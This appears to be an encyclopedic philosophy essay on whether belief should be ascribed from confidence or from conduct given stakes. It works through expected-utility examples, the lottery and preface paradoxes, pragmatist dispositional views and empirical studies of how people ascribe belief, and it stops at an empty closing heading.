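# Ascribing belief from behaviour and stakes: the agentic notion of belief

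## The question: two ways of deciding what someone believes

Philosophers use "belief" to mean the attitude people have towards whatever they take to be true. Most beliefs are mundane, such as the belief that people have heads or that a coffee mug is on the desk, both examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). What a person believes is a proposition, which is roughly what a sentence states. A belief ascription is a statement that someone or something believes a given proposition, such as "she believes the dam will fail". People ascribe beliefs all the time, mostly to make sense of what others do. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sydney walked to the fridge because Sydney thought there was beer in it and wanted one.

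There are two ways to judge whether an ascription of belief is correct. On one approach, a person believes the dam will fail if he or she is confident enough that it will. On the other, the person believes it if he or she acts as if the dam will fail, given what he or she stands to gain or lose. For most everyday beliefs the two approaches give the same result, because people who are confident of something generally act on it too. The results differ when someone has a great deal to lose from an unlikely event, or very little to lose from a likely one.

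The agentic notion of belief is the idea behind using someone's conduct to decide what they believe. The phrase is a descriptive label rather than an established term, and it covers a family of views, several of which have better-known names.

### Credence, utility and expected utility

A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). One standard way to measure it is through betting. For example, a ticket might pay $1 if a certain restaurant is open and nothing if it is closed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who thinks the restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed should pay up to $0.75 for the ticket, and so has a credence of 0.75 that it is open. Outright belief does not come in degrees, as when a person simply believes that the restaurant is open and sets off for dinner.

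The betting definition already defines credence by a person's choices. So the dispute over whether to judge belief by confidence or by conduct is more about which choices to look at than about whether to look inside people's heads. A small bet with a fixed prize comes close to isolating how likely a person thinks something is, whereas the decisions people actually face also depend on how much they value the possible outcomes.

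Decision theory, the study of rational choice, has a standard way of separating them. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* breaks a decision into acts (the options), states (the circumstances outside the agent's control) and outcomes (what each act leads to in each state). Each outcome gets a utility, a number for how good the agent considers it. Utility covers everything the agent cares about, not only self-interest. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities it might bring, weighted by the agent's credences in the states. On the standard theory, a rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility.

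In Schwarz's example, a hungry forager is 0.8 confident that a mushroom is a delicious paddy straw and 0.2 confident that it is a poisonous death cap. A good meal has utility +1, death −100, and going hungry −1. Eating the mushroom has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2. Leaving it alone has a utility of −1 whichever kind it is, so the forager leaves it. An onlooker would see the forager treating the mushroom as a death cap, even though the forager thinks it is four times as likely to be a paddy straw.

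### Ines, Bruno and the dam

Two people live below a dam. Ines gives the dam a 0.1 chance of failing, and if it fails she will lose nearly everything she cares about, a loss of 1000 units of utility. Bruno gives it a 0.6 chance, but he keeps little in the valley and would lose only 10. Either of them can move uphill beforehand, which would avert the whole loss but reduce their utility by 20. Moving doesn't affect whether the dam fails.

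Write c for a person's credence that the dam will fail, K for the cost of moving and L for the loss that moving averts. Someone who moves pays K in any case, so the expected utility of moving is −K. Someone who stays loses L if the dam fails and nothing if it holds, so the expected utility of staying is −cL. Moving is the better act when −K is greater than −cL, which is to say when

c > K/L.

A person should move, in other words, when credence exceeds the cost of moving divided by the loss averted.

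| | Ines | Bruno |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that the dam will fail (c) | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Loss averted by moving (L) | 1000 | 10 |
| Cost of moving (K) | 20 | 20 |
| Expected utility of moving | −20 | −20 |
| Expected utility of staying | −100 | −6 |
| Credence needed to justify moving (K/L) | 0.02 | 2 |
| Choice | moves | stays |

Forecasters give the users of weather forecasts the same rule. Palmer and Richardson write in *Decisions, decisions…!* that if a precaution costs a tenth of the loss it prevents, the user should take it whenever the forecast probability exceeds 0.1. Only the ratio of cost to loss matters, so Ines would still move if all her utilities were multiplied by seven, and nobody has to compare her units of utility with Bruno's.

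If we judge by confidence, Bruno believes that the dam will fail and Ines does not, because he thinks it will probably fail and she thinks it will probably hold. On the threshold view, believing a proposition means having a credence in it above some fixed level. If that level is 0.5, only Bruno believes that the dam will fail, and if it is 0.9, neither does. But no threshold would make Ines a believer and not Bruno.

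If we judge by what they do, we get the opposite answer. Ines has packed and left, as she would have if she had been certain of a flood, while Bruno is still at home.

Bruno would stay put even if he were certain that the dam would fail, because moving is twice as bad for him as the loss he would suffer. His credence would have to be 2 to justify moving, and credences can't exceed 1. His staying is therefore no sign that he thinks the dam is safe, but it also gives no ground for ascribing to him the belief that it will fail. The conflict between his conduct and his credence is clearer if his loss is 30. He would then move if he were certain of failure, but at a credence of 0.6 he still stays, since staying has an expected utility of −18 and moving −20. He does just what he would do if he were certain the dam would hold, even though he thinks it probably won't.

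Asking the two of them what they believe would not settle much. If Ines is candid, she will say that the dam will probably hold, and then go on packing. *Intellectualism* is the view that what people say and consciously judge takes priority over what they do when the two conflict. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* includes the case of an elite sportsplayer who makes incorrect statements about how one should play and then plays quite differently. Unlike the sportsplayer's, Ines's words and actions don't conflict, because both fit the same credence of 0.1 and the same loss of 1000, so the only puzzle is what to call her state.

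### What the agentic notion says exactly

On the agentic notion, an agent believes a proposition when its conduct, given its stakes, is organised around that proposition's being true. The stakes are how much the agent gains or loses from each act if the proposition is true and if it is false. Conduct is organised around a proposition when it meets two conditions. First, the agent acts as if the proposition were true, meaning that it chooses what it would choose if certain of it. Second, the agent would choose differently if certain that the proposition was false. Ines meets both conditions for the proposition that the dam will fail, because she moves, as she would if certain of failure, and would stay if certain of safety. Bruno, with his loss of 10, meets only the first. He stays, and would do so if certain of either outcome, so he acts as if the dam will fail and equally as if it will hold.

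Even this leaves a gap, because people make more than one decision. If Ines is offered a ticket that costs 0.5 and pays 1 if the dam fails, she turns it down at a credence of 0.1, as she would if she were certain the dam would hold. Her credence is the same in both decisions, but her move is organised around the dam's failing and her refusal of the bet around its holding. A defender of the agentic notion could reply that big decisions count for more than small ones, and that Ines has staked her whole way of life on the dam's failing and only pennies on its holding. That seems to me a fair reply, but it means that her stakes help settle what she believes as well as what she does.

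### Three claims inside the notion

The agentic notion runs together three claims that are worth keeping apart:

- The evidence claim: what an agent does is evidence of what it believes.
- The constitution claim: believing something consists in a pattern of conduct, including what the agent would do in other circumstances.
- The stakes claim: what an agent stands to gain or lose helps to fix which belief to ascribe to it, even when its credence stays the same.

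Hardly anyone denies the evidence claim, but it requires that the observer know something about what the agent wants. People who expect rain take umbrellas only if they mind getting wet. An observer who knows Ines's stakes can infer from her move only that her credence is above 0.02, since she would also have moved at 0.5 or 0.99. The observer can infer nothing about Bruno's credence from his staying, given his loss of 10.

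People can also dispute which belief the conduct is evidence of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which Heddy boards up her windows and stocks up on provisions, and it ascribes to her the belief that a hurricane *may* be coming. Someone could likewise take Ines's move as excellent evidence that she believes the dam may fail, without ascribing any stronger belief to her.

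Someone can accept the evidence claim without accepting the constitution claim. Many philosophers are representationalists, who hold that believing something involves having an inner representation of it that plays the right role in thought and action. Suppose Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, doesn't think about it for days, and then mentions it to his daughter during a video about molluscs. For a representationalist, the stored representation is the belief, or at least a necessary part of it, and the remark is an effect of the belief. On this view, conduct is a good sign of belief but does not constitute it, roughly as a fever is a good sign of an infection.

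Defenders of the constitution claim reverse the order. In a rough version that Schwarz describes in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, having a given set of beliefs and desires just is behaving as that set would make it sensible to behave. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, is a similar view. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024), which formally models how an observer works out what an agent believes, starts from a more cautious assumption, that talk of an agent's beliefs and goals is useful insofar as the agent's actions are approximately rational given them. A representationalist could adopt this assumption for modelling purposes without giving anything up, because it is about useful description.

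The constitution claim does not entail the stakes claim either. Suppose that Ines's mental states about the dam consist entirely in her pattern of choices. The pattern includes the move she makes and the bets she would refuse, and the simplest reading of it is a credence of 0.1 combined with a loss of 1000. A philosopher could accept all of that and still conclude that Ines does not believe the dam will fail, because a credence of 0.1 is too low for belief.

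If her credence is still 0.1 but her loss falls from 1000 to 100, the credence needed to justify moving rises to 0.2, and she stays put. She has learnt nothing about the dam, but everyone agrees that her best act has changed. According to the stakes claim, the right description of her beliefs may have changed too.

A case from MacFarlane (2023), in *Belief*, shows how far people can disagree about how to decide what someone believes. Sam's lunch is on the far side of a narrow board, and his credence that he will get across without falling is 0.99. Getting lunch has a utility of 1, and going without it −1. Over a shallow ditch, where falling also has a utility of −1, the expected utility of crossing is 0.98, and Sam crosses. Over a deep chasm, where falling has a utility of −1000, the expected utility of crossing is −9.01, and he stays where he is. MacFarlane says Sam believes in both cases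 that he will get across. Credence and utility explain the difference in what he does, and on MacFarlane's view the role of belief is instead to track what a person would accept as a reason.

The philosopher Brian Weatherson would describe Sam differently. On his 2005 account, in MacFarlane's rough summary, a person believes a proposition when taking it as given would change none of the preferences that matter. Sam believes he will get across the ditch, because taking this as given changes none of those preferences. At the chasm, taking it as given would lead him to cross the board, so he does not believe it there. The economist John Harsanyi gave a similar example in 1985. He might for years treat it as practically certain, on rather thin evidence, that his neighbour owns the house next door, but find he can no longer do so once he thinks of buying it.

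Weatherson's account explains outright belief in terms of credences and utilities. It leaves open whether those are patterns of behaviour or states in the head, so it does not depend on the constitution claim.

Sam and Harsanyi also differ from Ines in that they begin with high confidence and lose a belief as the stakes rise, whereas she begins with low confidence and, on the agentic notion, gains one because her stakes are high. It is consistent to accept that high stakes can remove a belief but deny that they can create one. Believing something may well require more than high confidence, but it wouldn't follow that a person can believe it with low confidence.

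## Why a level of confidence may not settle what someone believes

The threshold view, also called the Lockean thesis, makes belief a matter of confidence alone. On this view, someone believes a claim when their credence in it exceeds a fixed level, t. Defenders usually put t between 0.5 and 1, according to *Belief and credence* (Jackson 2018).

The view is attractively simple. It needs only one kind of mental state, since a high enough credence counts as a belief, and it explains why people who grow more confident of something tend to end up believing it. It also doesn't matter much if nobody can say exactly where t lies. As MacFarlane puts it, drawing on David Christensen, people who can measure height in centimetres still find the word "tall" useful, and "believes" could likewise be a rough word for high credence. But physicists have no use for "tall", and psychologists may have no use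 for "believes" if credences already explain what people do.

### The lottery and the preface

The lottery paradox can be set up with a fair lottery that has 1000 tickets and exactly one winner, and a threshold t of 0.99. Someone who knows how the lottery works has a credence of 0.999 that ticket 1 will lose. That is above 0.99, so on the threshold view they believe that ticket 1 will lose. They believe the same of every other ticket. But they also believe, with a credence of 1, that one of the tickets will win, so their 1001 beliefs can't all be true.

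With a confidence threshold, someone can also believe each of several claims without believing that all of them are true. The person's credence that tickets 1 to k will all lose is 1 − k/1000. For nine tickets it is 0.991, so the person believes that all nine will lose. For ten it is 0.99, which is not above the threshold. The person therefore believes of each of the ten tickets that it will lose, but does not believe that all ten will.

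A bigger lottery raises the same problem for a higher threshold t. With N tickets, the credence that a given ticket will lose is 1 − 1/N, which is above t whenever N is greater than 1/(1 − t). If t is 0.9999, 10,001 tickets are enough.

The paradox relies on two requirements that Wedgwood, in *Outright Belief*, together calls deductive cogency. One is that people who deduce a conclusion from several of their beliefs should either believe it or give up one of the premises. The other is that a person's beliefs should be consistent with each other. Wedgwood reports that the overwhelming majority of philosophers who have written on the subject think belief involves a disposition to meet these requirements.

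Setting t at certainty would avoid the paradox, because nobody is certain that a particular ticket will lose. But then people would believe very little. Jackson is about 99% confident that the car is in the parking lot outside, and that would not be enough to believe it.

Even a credence of 1 may not be enough for belief. Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, imagines that Indira knows a fair coin will be tossed infinitely many times. The chance that the first n tosses all land heads is 1/2ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows, so her credence that tails will come up at least once is 1. The same calculation gives every other exact sequence of heads and tails a probability of 0. If Indira believed everything in which she had a credence of 1, she would believe of each possible sequence that it won't happen, while knowing that one of them will. The lottery paradox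 therefore arises even when the threshold for belief is a credence of 1.

The preface paradox has the same structure as the lottery paradox. Suppose a historian writes a book that makes 1000 claims, checks each one carefully, and has a credence of 0.995 in each. If t is 0.99, the historian believes every claim. But if the possible errors are independent, the historian's credence that all 1000 claims are true is 0.995^1000, or about 0.007. The credence that the book contains at least one mistake is then about 0.993, which is also above t, so the historian believes that too and may apologise for it in the preface.

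This version is less of a problem for the threshold view. It is natural to say that a ticket-holder doesn't quite believe that the ticket will lose, but hardly anyone would say that a historian doesn't believe a date they have just checked in the archive. And the historian would be foolish to think that such a long book contained no mistakes. A defender of the threshold view can conclude that rational people have inconsistent beliefs all the time, and that the requirement of joint consistency was wrong. Wedgwood names Christensen and Scott Sturgeon as two of the few philosophers who disagree with the majority.

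Giving up joint consistency is a smaller loss than one might expect. Suppose someone has coherent credences and believes every proposition in which their credence is above 0.99. Each of these beliefs then has a chance of less than 0.01 of being false. If a set of them is inconsistent, at least one must be false, so those chances must add up to at least 1, which takes more than 100 beliefs. Any 100 of the person's beliefs are therefore consistent with each other. The person will also believe whatever follows from any single belief, since it is at least as probable as that belief. They are no longer entitled to combine many slightly doubtful premises and believe whatever follows, but it's not obvious that anyone should want to do that.

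Hannes Leitgeb has shown that a threshold view can keep deductive cogency, but the threshold, and so what someone believes, then depends on which question is being discussed. As MacFarlane explains, if the possibilities under discussion are coarse enough, there is a threshold below 1 at which deductions from a person's beliefs never lead to a conclusion that falls below it. If the question is only whether ticket 1 will win, a person can safely believe that it won't. If the question is which of the 1000 tickets will win, the threshold has to rise to at least 0.999, and the person no longer believes of any ticket that it will lose.

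### High confidence without belief

Other objections do not depend on combining beliefs. Williamson describes a cautious woman, Lottie, who has one of 10,000 lottery tickets. Her credence that it will lose is 0.9999, but she refrains from forming a belief either way. The ticket wins. According to Williamson, Lottie was not mistaken about anything, since the chance of losing really was 0.9999. She would have been mistaken if she had believed that her ticket would lose, so she did not believe it.

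A defender of the threshold view could insist that Lottie was mistaken, though not at fault. People who say "I don't think I'll win" and then win do tend to admit they were wrong. Williamson's other example is harder to explain away. A juror may think it very probable that the accused is guilty, yet hold off believing it until the lawyers have made their closing arguments.

In a case from Lara Buchak, which MacFarlane discusses, a phone disappears from a room containing one man and two women. The owner learns from statistics that men commit 98% of phone thefts, and becomes very confident that the man took it. Buchak and MacFarlane think it would be inappropriate to resent him on that basis. If instead the man has a suspicious bulge in his jacket and won't make eye contact, the owner may well believe that he took it, and resent him, even with a lower credence than the statistics supported.

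If that is right, belief can't be credence above some threshold, because someone can believe at the lower credence without believing at the higher one. The argument works only if the owner lacks belief in the statistical case. Someone could reply that the owner does believe the man is guilty, but that fair resentment also requires evidence about him in particular. MacFarlane instead thinks that resenting someone for stealing a phone includes believing that they stole it.

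### How much confidence does belief need?

These cases suggest that belief requires more than high credence, but Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre (2016) argue in *Belief is Weak* that it requires much less than philosophers usually suppose. Suppose a football fan gives Liverpool a 0.3 chance of winning the league and no other team more than 0.15. If asked who will win, the fan can sincerely say "I think Liverpool will win", despite thinking that Liverpool probably won't. It is also normal to say that Mary believes it's raining but isn't sure.

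Their argument also draws on what happens when speakers add "not". "Mary doesn't think it will rain" usually means that she thinks it won't. "Mary isn't sure it will rain" does not mean that she is sure it won't. Linguists call the first pattern neg-raising, and it is typical of weak verbs such as "want" rather than strong ones such as "need". In the rough account that Hawthorne and his colleagues propose, to believe something may require finding it significantly more likely than the salient alternatives, and more likely than some level that depends on the context. That level can be well below 0.5. (It doesn't follow that Ines believes the dam will fail, since she thinks it much more likely to hold.)

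Williamson accepts that "believe" is often weak but denies that it always is. The standard for "tall" is different for towers in a medieval Italian town than for towers in New York, and the standard for "believe" may vary in a similar way. A preacher who tells a congregation that they must believe Jesus can save them is asking for more than the opinion that he probably can. People also say things like "he thinks Spurs will win, but he doesn't fully believe it", which suggests that they recognise a stronger state.

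Williamson also asks why people would talk so much about such a weak state. If someone's credence in dry weather falls from 0.51 to 0.49, on a weak account they go from believing that it will be dry to believing that it won't. But they have to plan for both kinds of weather at either credence, so the change makes almost no difference to what they do. Williamson suggests instead that people judge whether someone believes something by comparing that person with a typical believer. When a question offers a list of answers, people pick the closest match. So it sounds right to say that the fan thinks Liverpool will win if the question was "which team?", but wrong if the question was "will Liverpool win or not?".

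Clarke, in *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, also replies on linguistic grounds, pointing to other everyday English expressions that ascribe belief but fail the tests for weakness. Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, is less concerned with the English words. A television pundit might say "I think Tranmere will win" when their credence in a Tranmere win is barely higher than their credence in a win for any other team, but no responsible pundit would use a Tranmere win as a starting point for deciding what to do.

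Weatherson's main argument is about means and ends. Philosophers of action widely accept that something has gone wrong if a person intends to achieve an end, believes that a certain step is necessary for it, has thought clearly about this, and still does not intend to take the step. Suppose Zach intends to get rid of his cough. His best guess, with a credence of 0.3, is that only an operation will do it, and he gives none of his four other guesses a credence above 0.2. On the weak account, he may well believe that he needs an operation. But he can coherently intend to get rid of the cough without intending to have the operation. If all belief were this weak, Weatherson says, the whole literature on means and ends would rest on a mistake.

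Both sides may be largely right. Hawthorne and his colleagues have good evidence about how people use the word "believe", and Weatherson has a good argument that reasoning about what to do requires a stronger state. Either way, a single fixed threshold of confidence gives the wrong result about the football fan if it is high and about Zach if it is low.

### Belief and credence as different attitudes

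If neither a high threshold nor a low one works, perhaps belief isn't a kind of credence. One alternative is that credence is a kind of belief, so that having a credence of 0.99 in rain is the same as believing that the probability of rain is 0.99. Wedgwood objects that nobody measured the probability of propositions precisely until the seventeenth century, so on this view Plato and Aristotle would have had no levels of confidence.

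Jackson (2019), in *Belief and Credence*, defends dualism, the view that belief and credence are separate attitudes and neither reduces to the other. In Jackson's account, beliefs let people take a stand on what the world is like, underlie attitudes such as praise and blame, and simplify reasoning. Credences are also needed, partly to explain what animals and young children do.

An example of Weatherson's shows how reasoning from a belief differs from reasoning from a high credence. Sully and Mack can each take one of two free bets. Bet A pays $50 if the Boston Red Sox win baseball's World Series this year. Bet B pays $60 if this year's winner is the team that won in 2004. Sully takes it as given that the Red Sox won in 2004, sees that B can't do worse than A and might do better, and chooses B. Mack wonders whether they really won that year, decides that they very probably did, and chooses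 B because it will very probably do better. Since both choose B, an observer who saw only their choices could not tell which of them was taking the 2004 result for granted.

Williamson gives a reason to think that full belief simplifies reasoning. Someone who believes "A or B" and then learns "not A" can conclude "B". Credences don't allow such a simple step. If "A or B" and "not A" each have a credence of 0.8, the credence in "B" could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8.

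Dualism also separates what someone believes from what they act on. According to Jackson, when a lot is at stake, a person can rationally keep believing something but should rely on their credence instead of the belief. On that view, a person's refusal to act on a proposition when the stakes are high is poor evidence that they do not believe it.

MacFarlane doubts that keeping two attitudes for the same job saves any effort. Someone choosing between the Berlin underground and a taxi to get to an appointment may simply assume that the underground will take 30 minutes and cost 2 euros, ignoring the possibility of a strike. But they can't ignore it if missing the appointment would be a disaster, so they have to keep track of whether the stakes are that high. MacFarlane compares this with a parent who lets a teenager drive but must be ready to take over at any moment, which takes as much attention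 as driving. The objection weakens the claim that beliefs save effort, but it doesn't affect the arguments from blame or from having a view of the world.

### Belief for the sake of other people

MacFarlane himself proposes that belief tracks what a person would accept as a reason. This gives belief a different role, because on his view people exchange reasons when they need to coordinate with each other. Nobody can match all their credences to someone else's, but the members of a hiring committee can agree to appoint a candidate because she is the most highly rated teacher, even if they disagree about much else.

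This would explain why a false belief is incorrect however well the evidence supported it, since a reason has to be a fact. A credence of 0.94 that four coins won't all land heads is not incorrect in that way, even if all four land heads. It would also explain why blame doesn't simply rise and fall with confidence. In an example of Buchak's, someone who is 0.99 confident that you stole a candy bar, and fully believes it, feels a little indignation. With a credence of only 0.2 that you robbed a hungry orphan, the same person feels none, even though the expected amount of blame is greater.

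MacFarlane's view would be a problem for the agentic notion, because what people do would be evidence about their credences and utilities rather than their beliefs. Dogs would have credences but no beliefs, and MacFarlane says the same of an AI that never has to reason with anyone else. Raising the stakes would not justify ascribing a different belief unless it also changed what the person would accept as a reason.

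David Owens gives the example of a woman who has always heard that her ancestors made their money from slavery, and who is ashamed of it. Someone offers her a bet that pays $1 if the story is true and costs her $100 if it isn't. She should take the bet only if her credence is above 100/101, or about 0.99, and she reasonably declines. She would also decline if she were certain the story was false, but she couldn't be ashamed of how her ancestors made their money unless she believed the story.

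A defender of the agentic notion can reply, as with Ines's small bet, that one wager is weak evidence of what someone believes. The woman's shame may also affect how she talks about her family and what she does with her inheritance. Giving and accepting reasons is itself something people do, so beliefs as MacFarlane understands them still show in conduct, though in a narrower range of it. Williamson thinks that animals without language and very small children can act on what they believe. If he is right, belief helps explain action even where nobody exchanges reasons.

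### How people ascribe belief in practice

The philosophers in these disputes often appeal to what sounds natural to say, and psychologists have tested this. Westra, in *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition*, argues that people use two concepts of belief. They use one, which Westra calls the epistemic concept, to track what others take to be true. It appears in a test for young children in which Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. From about age four and a half, children generally predict that Sally will look in the basket, because that is where she thinks the marble is.

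The other concept, symbolic belief, has more to do with a person's identity and loyalties. Millions of Americans believed in 2016 that senior Democrats were running a child abuse ring in the basement of a Washington pizzeria. One man turned up with a rifle to free the children, while other believers shared the story and left bad reviews of the restaurant. An observer who assumed that these others believed it the way Sally believes her marble is in the basket would have predicted much more drastic action. Most of them hardly believed it on the agentic notion, though they certainly did in the ordinary English sense.

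Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2025), in *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind*, tested whether people draw such a distinction when the content of the belief stays the same. They ran three online studies with 1,843 adults in the United States. In the first, each participant read one of eight short stories. In one pair, Adam hears a rumour that his old friend John stole from a charity, and does not accept it. In one version he wants to know the truth and would change his mind if he saw strong evidence. In the other he wants to be a loyal friend and would struggle to accept even strong evidence.

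Participants then chose the most natural way to describe Adam's state of mind. In the stories about loyalty, faith and similar motives, the odds of choosing "believes" rather than "thinks" were about 2.4 times as high as in the stories about evidence. The odds were about 2.7 times as high for saying that the character "decided to believe" the claim rather than "decided whether to believe" it, and about 1.7 times as high for saying that the character simply believed it rather than gave it some probability. The characters did not seem significantly more certain to participants in one kind of story than in the other, and all three effects remained when the researchers controlled for certainty.

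The second study reversed the inference. Participants read about two people who agreed on something, such as that there is alien life on Earth, but put it differently. One might state it flatly while the other gave it a 98% chance. Participants then judged, on a scale from −3 to 3, which person cared more about evidence and accuracy. They leaned towards the one who gave a probability, said "think" or had "decided whether to believe". After adjustment for certainty, the average lean ranged from 0.4 to 1.7 points, and it was smallest when the two people differed only in saying "think" or "believe".

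In the third study, participants guessed which of the two people had taken a given action. Some actions made sense only if the belief was true, such as anonymously giving $1000 to research on threats from aliens. Others mainly showed the person's stance, such as becoming a spokesperson for alien enthusiasts. Participants were more inclined to link the first kind of action than the second with the person who gave a probability or said "think", by 0.6 to 0.9 points on the same scale.

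But on average, participants thought the person who spoke flatly, or said "believe", was more likely to do both kinds of thing. Vesga and colleagues attribute this to that person seeming more certain. So perceived confidence still strongly influenced what participants expected people to do, even though it did not account for all the differences.

Vesga and colleagues describe their effects as relatively small and think this is because they kept the content of the beliefs the same. The results are good evidence that everyday belief ascriptions convey more than a level of confidence. They are only indirect evidence that the mind contains more than one kind of belief, since people could draw a useful distinction that doesn't match any real difference between mental states. The studies also did not vary how much the believers stood to gain or lose, so they can't show whether people ascribe different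 beliefs when the stakes change.

The case against a fixed threshold is therefore fairly strong, but it does not show that the agentic notion is correct. Leitgeb lets the threshold vary with the question under discussion, Jackson treats belief as an attitude separate from confidence, and MacFarlane makes belief depend on what a person would accept as a reason. A philosopher could adopt any of these views and still deny that conduct or stakes determine what someone believes.

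## Belief as a disposition to act

Belief could be a readiness to act rather than a level of confidence. The Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain developed this idea at length in the mid-nineteenth century. In *The Emotions and the Will*, he wrote that belief "has no meaning, except in reference to our actions".

Bain begins with a thirsty animal. If it already has water at its lips, it drinks because drinking relieves the thirst, and we don't need the word "belief" to explain that. But running to a brook doesn't relieve thirst. The animal keeps running, as hard as if it were already drinking, because it trusts that the glistening surface ahead will quench its thirst. Bain took this trust to be the simplest form of belief, and thought that even the humblest insect with a fixed home has it. He also held that the real opposite of belief is doubt, not disbelief. A traveller at a fork who believes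 that the left-hand road leads home disbelieves that the right-hand one does, and can walk on, while a traveller in doubt is stuck.

Beliefs that nobody acts on are harder to explain as dispositions to act. Bain believed that the earth is 25,000 miles round, and he explained this as being prepared to rely on the figure if he ever had to sail round the world. He was never going to travel to Sirius, so he said that people who believe the astronomers' distances rely on the same kind of calculation for practical purposes on earth. He also remembered running up against a wall the day before to avoid a carriage. He had no plans to act on this memory, but he called it a belief because it affected him in the same way as memories that he did act on. He added that he would avoid the spot if it might happen again, but he had already used a feeling to identify the memory as a belief.

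Charles Sanders Peirce, the American founder of pragmatism, described belief as a habit. *The Fixation of Belief* gives the example of the Assassins, who rushed to their deaths at their leader's command because they believed that obedience would bring them everlasting happiness. A belief need not make people act at once, but it prepares them to act in a certain way when the occasion arises. The feeling of believing is only a fairly reliable sign that the habit is there. *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* adds that two beliefs differ only if they would lead people to act differently in some possible circumstance, however improbable. This accounts for beliefs about the stars better than Bain's answer does, because someone who thinks Sirius is close would prepare differently for a trip there than someone who thinks it is far away, even though neither will ever go.

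The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey took up the idea in the 1920s. *The Next Swan* explains that Ramsey thought of a belief as a mental state that tends to produce certain actions, and called it "a map of neighbouring space by which we steer". He also developed a way of measuring degrees of belief from choices. His 1929 manuscript *General Propositions and Causality* similarly treats laws of nature as rules that people use in judging. Someone who accepts that all Fs are Gs will regard the next F they meet as a G.

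We can't predict what people will do from their beliefs alone, because their actions also depend on what they want. On the usual modern formula, therefore, someone who believes p is disposed to do what would satisfy their desires if p were true. For example, Sydney, who wanted a beer and walked to the fridge, did what would satisfy that desire if there was beer in the fridge. Van Leeuwen, in *The Motivational Role of Belief*, calls this the standard characterization and credits Donald Davidson with the classic statement of it.

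Peirce also thought the stakes matter. In a lecture of 1898, which Christopher Hookway discusses in *Belief, Confidence, and the Method of Science*, he defined full belief as willingness to act on a proposition "in vital crises", and mere opinion as willingness to act on it in relatively insignificant affairs. In another lecture that year he described belief as willingness to risk a great deal on a proposition. The two definitions give different answers about Ines, who thinks the dam has a 0.1 chance of failing and moves anyway. She is acting in a vital crisis, but she has risked very little on the dam's failing, because if it holds she has lost only 20 units by moving.

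### Saying it and living it

Bain thought that people who inherit a religion, but never do, hope or fear anything because of it, do not believe it. Schwitzgebel (2017) defends a milder version of that judgement in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*. On the pragmatic approach he prefers, a person who sincerely endorses a claim must also live accordingly to believe it. He opposes intellectualism, which he defines as the view that sincerely endorsing a claim on reflection is enough, or very nearly enough, for believing it. Saul Kripke, for instance, proposed that normal English speakers believe whatever they sincerely assent to on reflection.

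Schwitzgebel's main example is Daniel, a thirty-year-old graduate student who sincerely says that low-paid workers deserve at least as much respect as well-paid ones. Daniel feels no doubt about this, argues the point with his right-leaning uncle and makes a policy of tipping generously. Yet he defers without thinking to doctors, lawyers and engineers, but not to the people who serve his food. If a poorly dressed customer in a shop interrupted a well-dressed one, he would find it rude, but the reverse would usually not bother him. His attempts to show respect tend to go badly, as when he corners a busser in a diner to say that clearing tables is just as valuable as writing philosophy. Occasionally, though, he listens to a poor person's story and connects with them.

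An intellectualist would say that Daniel believes in equal respect. Schwitzgebel thinks the question of whether he does has no simple yes-or-no answer, because Daniel has many of the dispositions that go with the belief and lacks many others. Schwitzgebel calls this in-between belief and compares it to being courageous in some ways and cowardly in others. It differs from middling confidence, since Daniel feels completely sure.

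Falling short of belief is not a separate attitude either. Tumulty (2011), in *Delusions and Not-Quite-Beliefs*, compares it to failing to carry the tune of "Tea for Two", which doesn't mean the singer is singing a different song. Tumulty applies the idea to people with Capgras delusion, who may say that an impostor has replaced their spouse, but calmly keep sharing a bed with the supposed impostor and never report a kidnapping.

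Schwitzgebel treats this verdict as a choice about how to use the word "belief". He thinks the word is loose enough that philosophers could reasonably classify Daniel in more than one way, so they should choose the usage that serves them best. His main argument is that such a central word should refer to what matters most, and that how people act and react in general matters more than what they endorse when they stop to think. He would therefore use "belief" for the general pattern and "judgment" for the endorsement.

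He thinks this would be an improvement for several reasons. Calling Daniel a believer would imply that he already has what matters most, even though changing one's life is harder than talking. It would also narrow philosophy, because philosophers of action and knowledge have mostly wanted to understand what people rely on and take for granted, not just what they would say if asked. And it would let Daniel find out what he believes just by asking himself whether low-paid workers deserve respect, whereas on the pragmatic approach he also has to look at how he treats them.

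Ordinary usage gives some support to both sides. If a friend asks Daniel whether he believes in equal respect, the natural answer is yes, and "it's complex" would mislead. But his grandmother might ask whether he really believes it, given how he behaves, and two custodians might say, with some justification, that he doesn't think people like them deserve much respect. Schwitzgebel attributes this to people using belief ascriptions both to report what someone would say and to predict what they will do. A single ascription usually serves both purposes, but none does in Daniel's case.

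The best intellectualist reply is that the pragmatic approach excuses Daniel too easily. If he fully believes in equal respect, he is acting against his own beliefs and has every reason to be embarrassed, whereas if he only half believes in it, his half-hearted respect fits his beliefs rather well. Schwitzgebel doubts that many people would excuse themselves in this way. He also points out that people sometimes act more wisely than they speak. Nancy sincerely says that her underachieving son will soon be one of his company's top salespeople, but much of what she does is more realistic, and it would be no improvement if she started acting on what she says.

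Schwitzgebel admits that his arguments are partly conjectures about what would follow from different ways of talking. Even if the conjectures are right, they show only that philosophers would do well not to apply the word "belief" to Daniel. An intellectualist could accept this and still doubt that it reveals anything new about him.

The pragmatic approach can allow that people believe something even if they sometimes fail to act on it. In the comments on *Against Intellectualism about Belief* (2021), a short statement of the view, Schwitzgebel allows that people can believe they should do something and rarely do it, if they also feel guilty, plan ahead to avoid temptation or ask friends for help. Simply saying "I should" is not enough. He also allows that the answer can depend on the period in question. Someone who has all the dispositions of a believer in church on Sunday but lapses into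 atheism on Monday is an in-between case when considered over the whole week.

### Belief with a contrary habit

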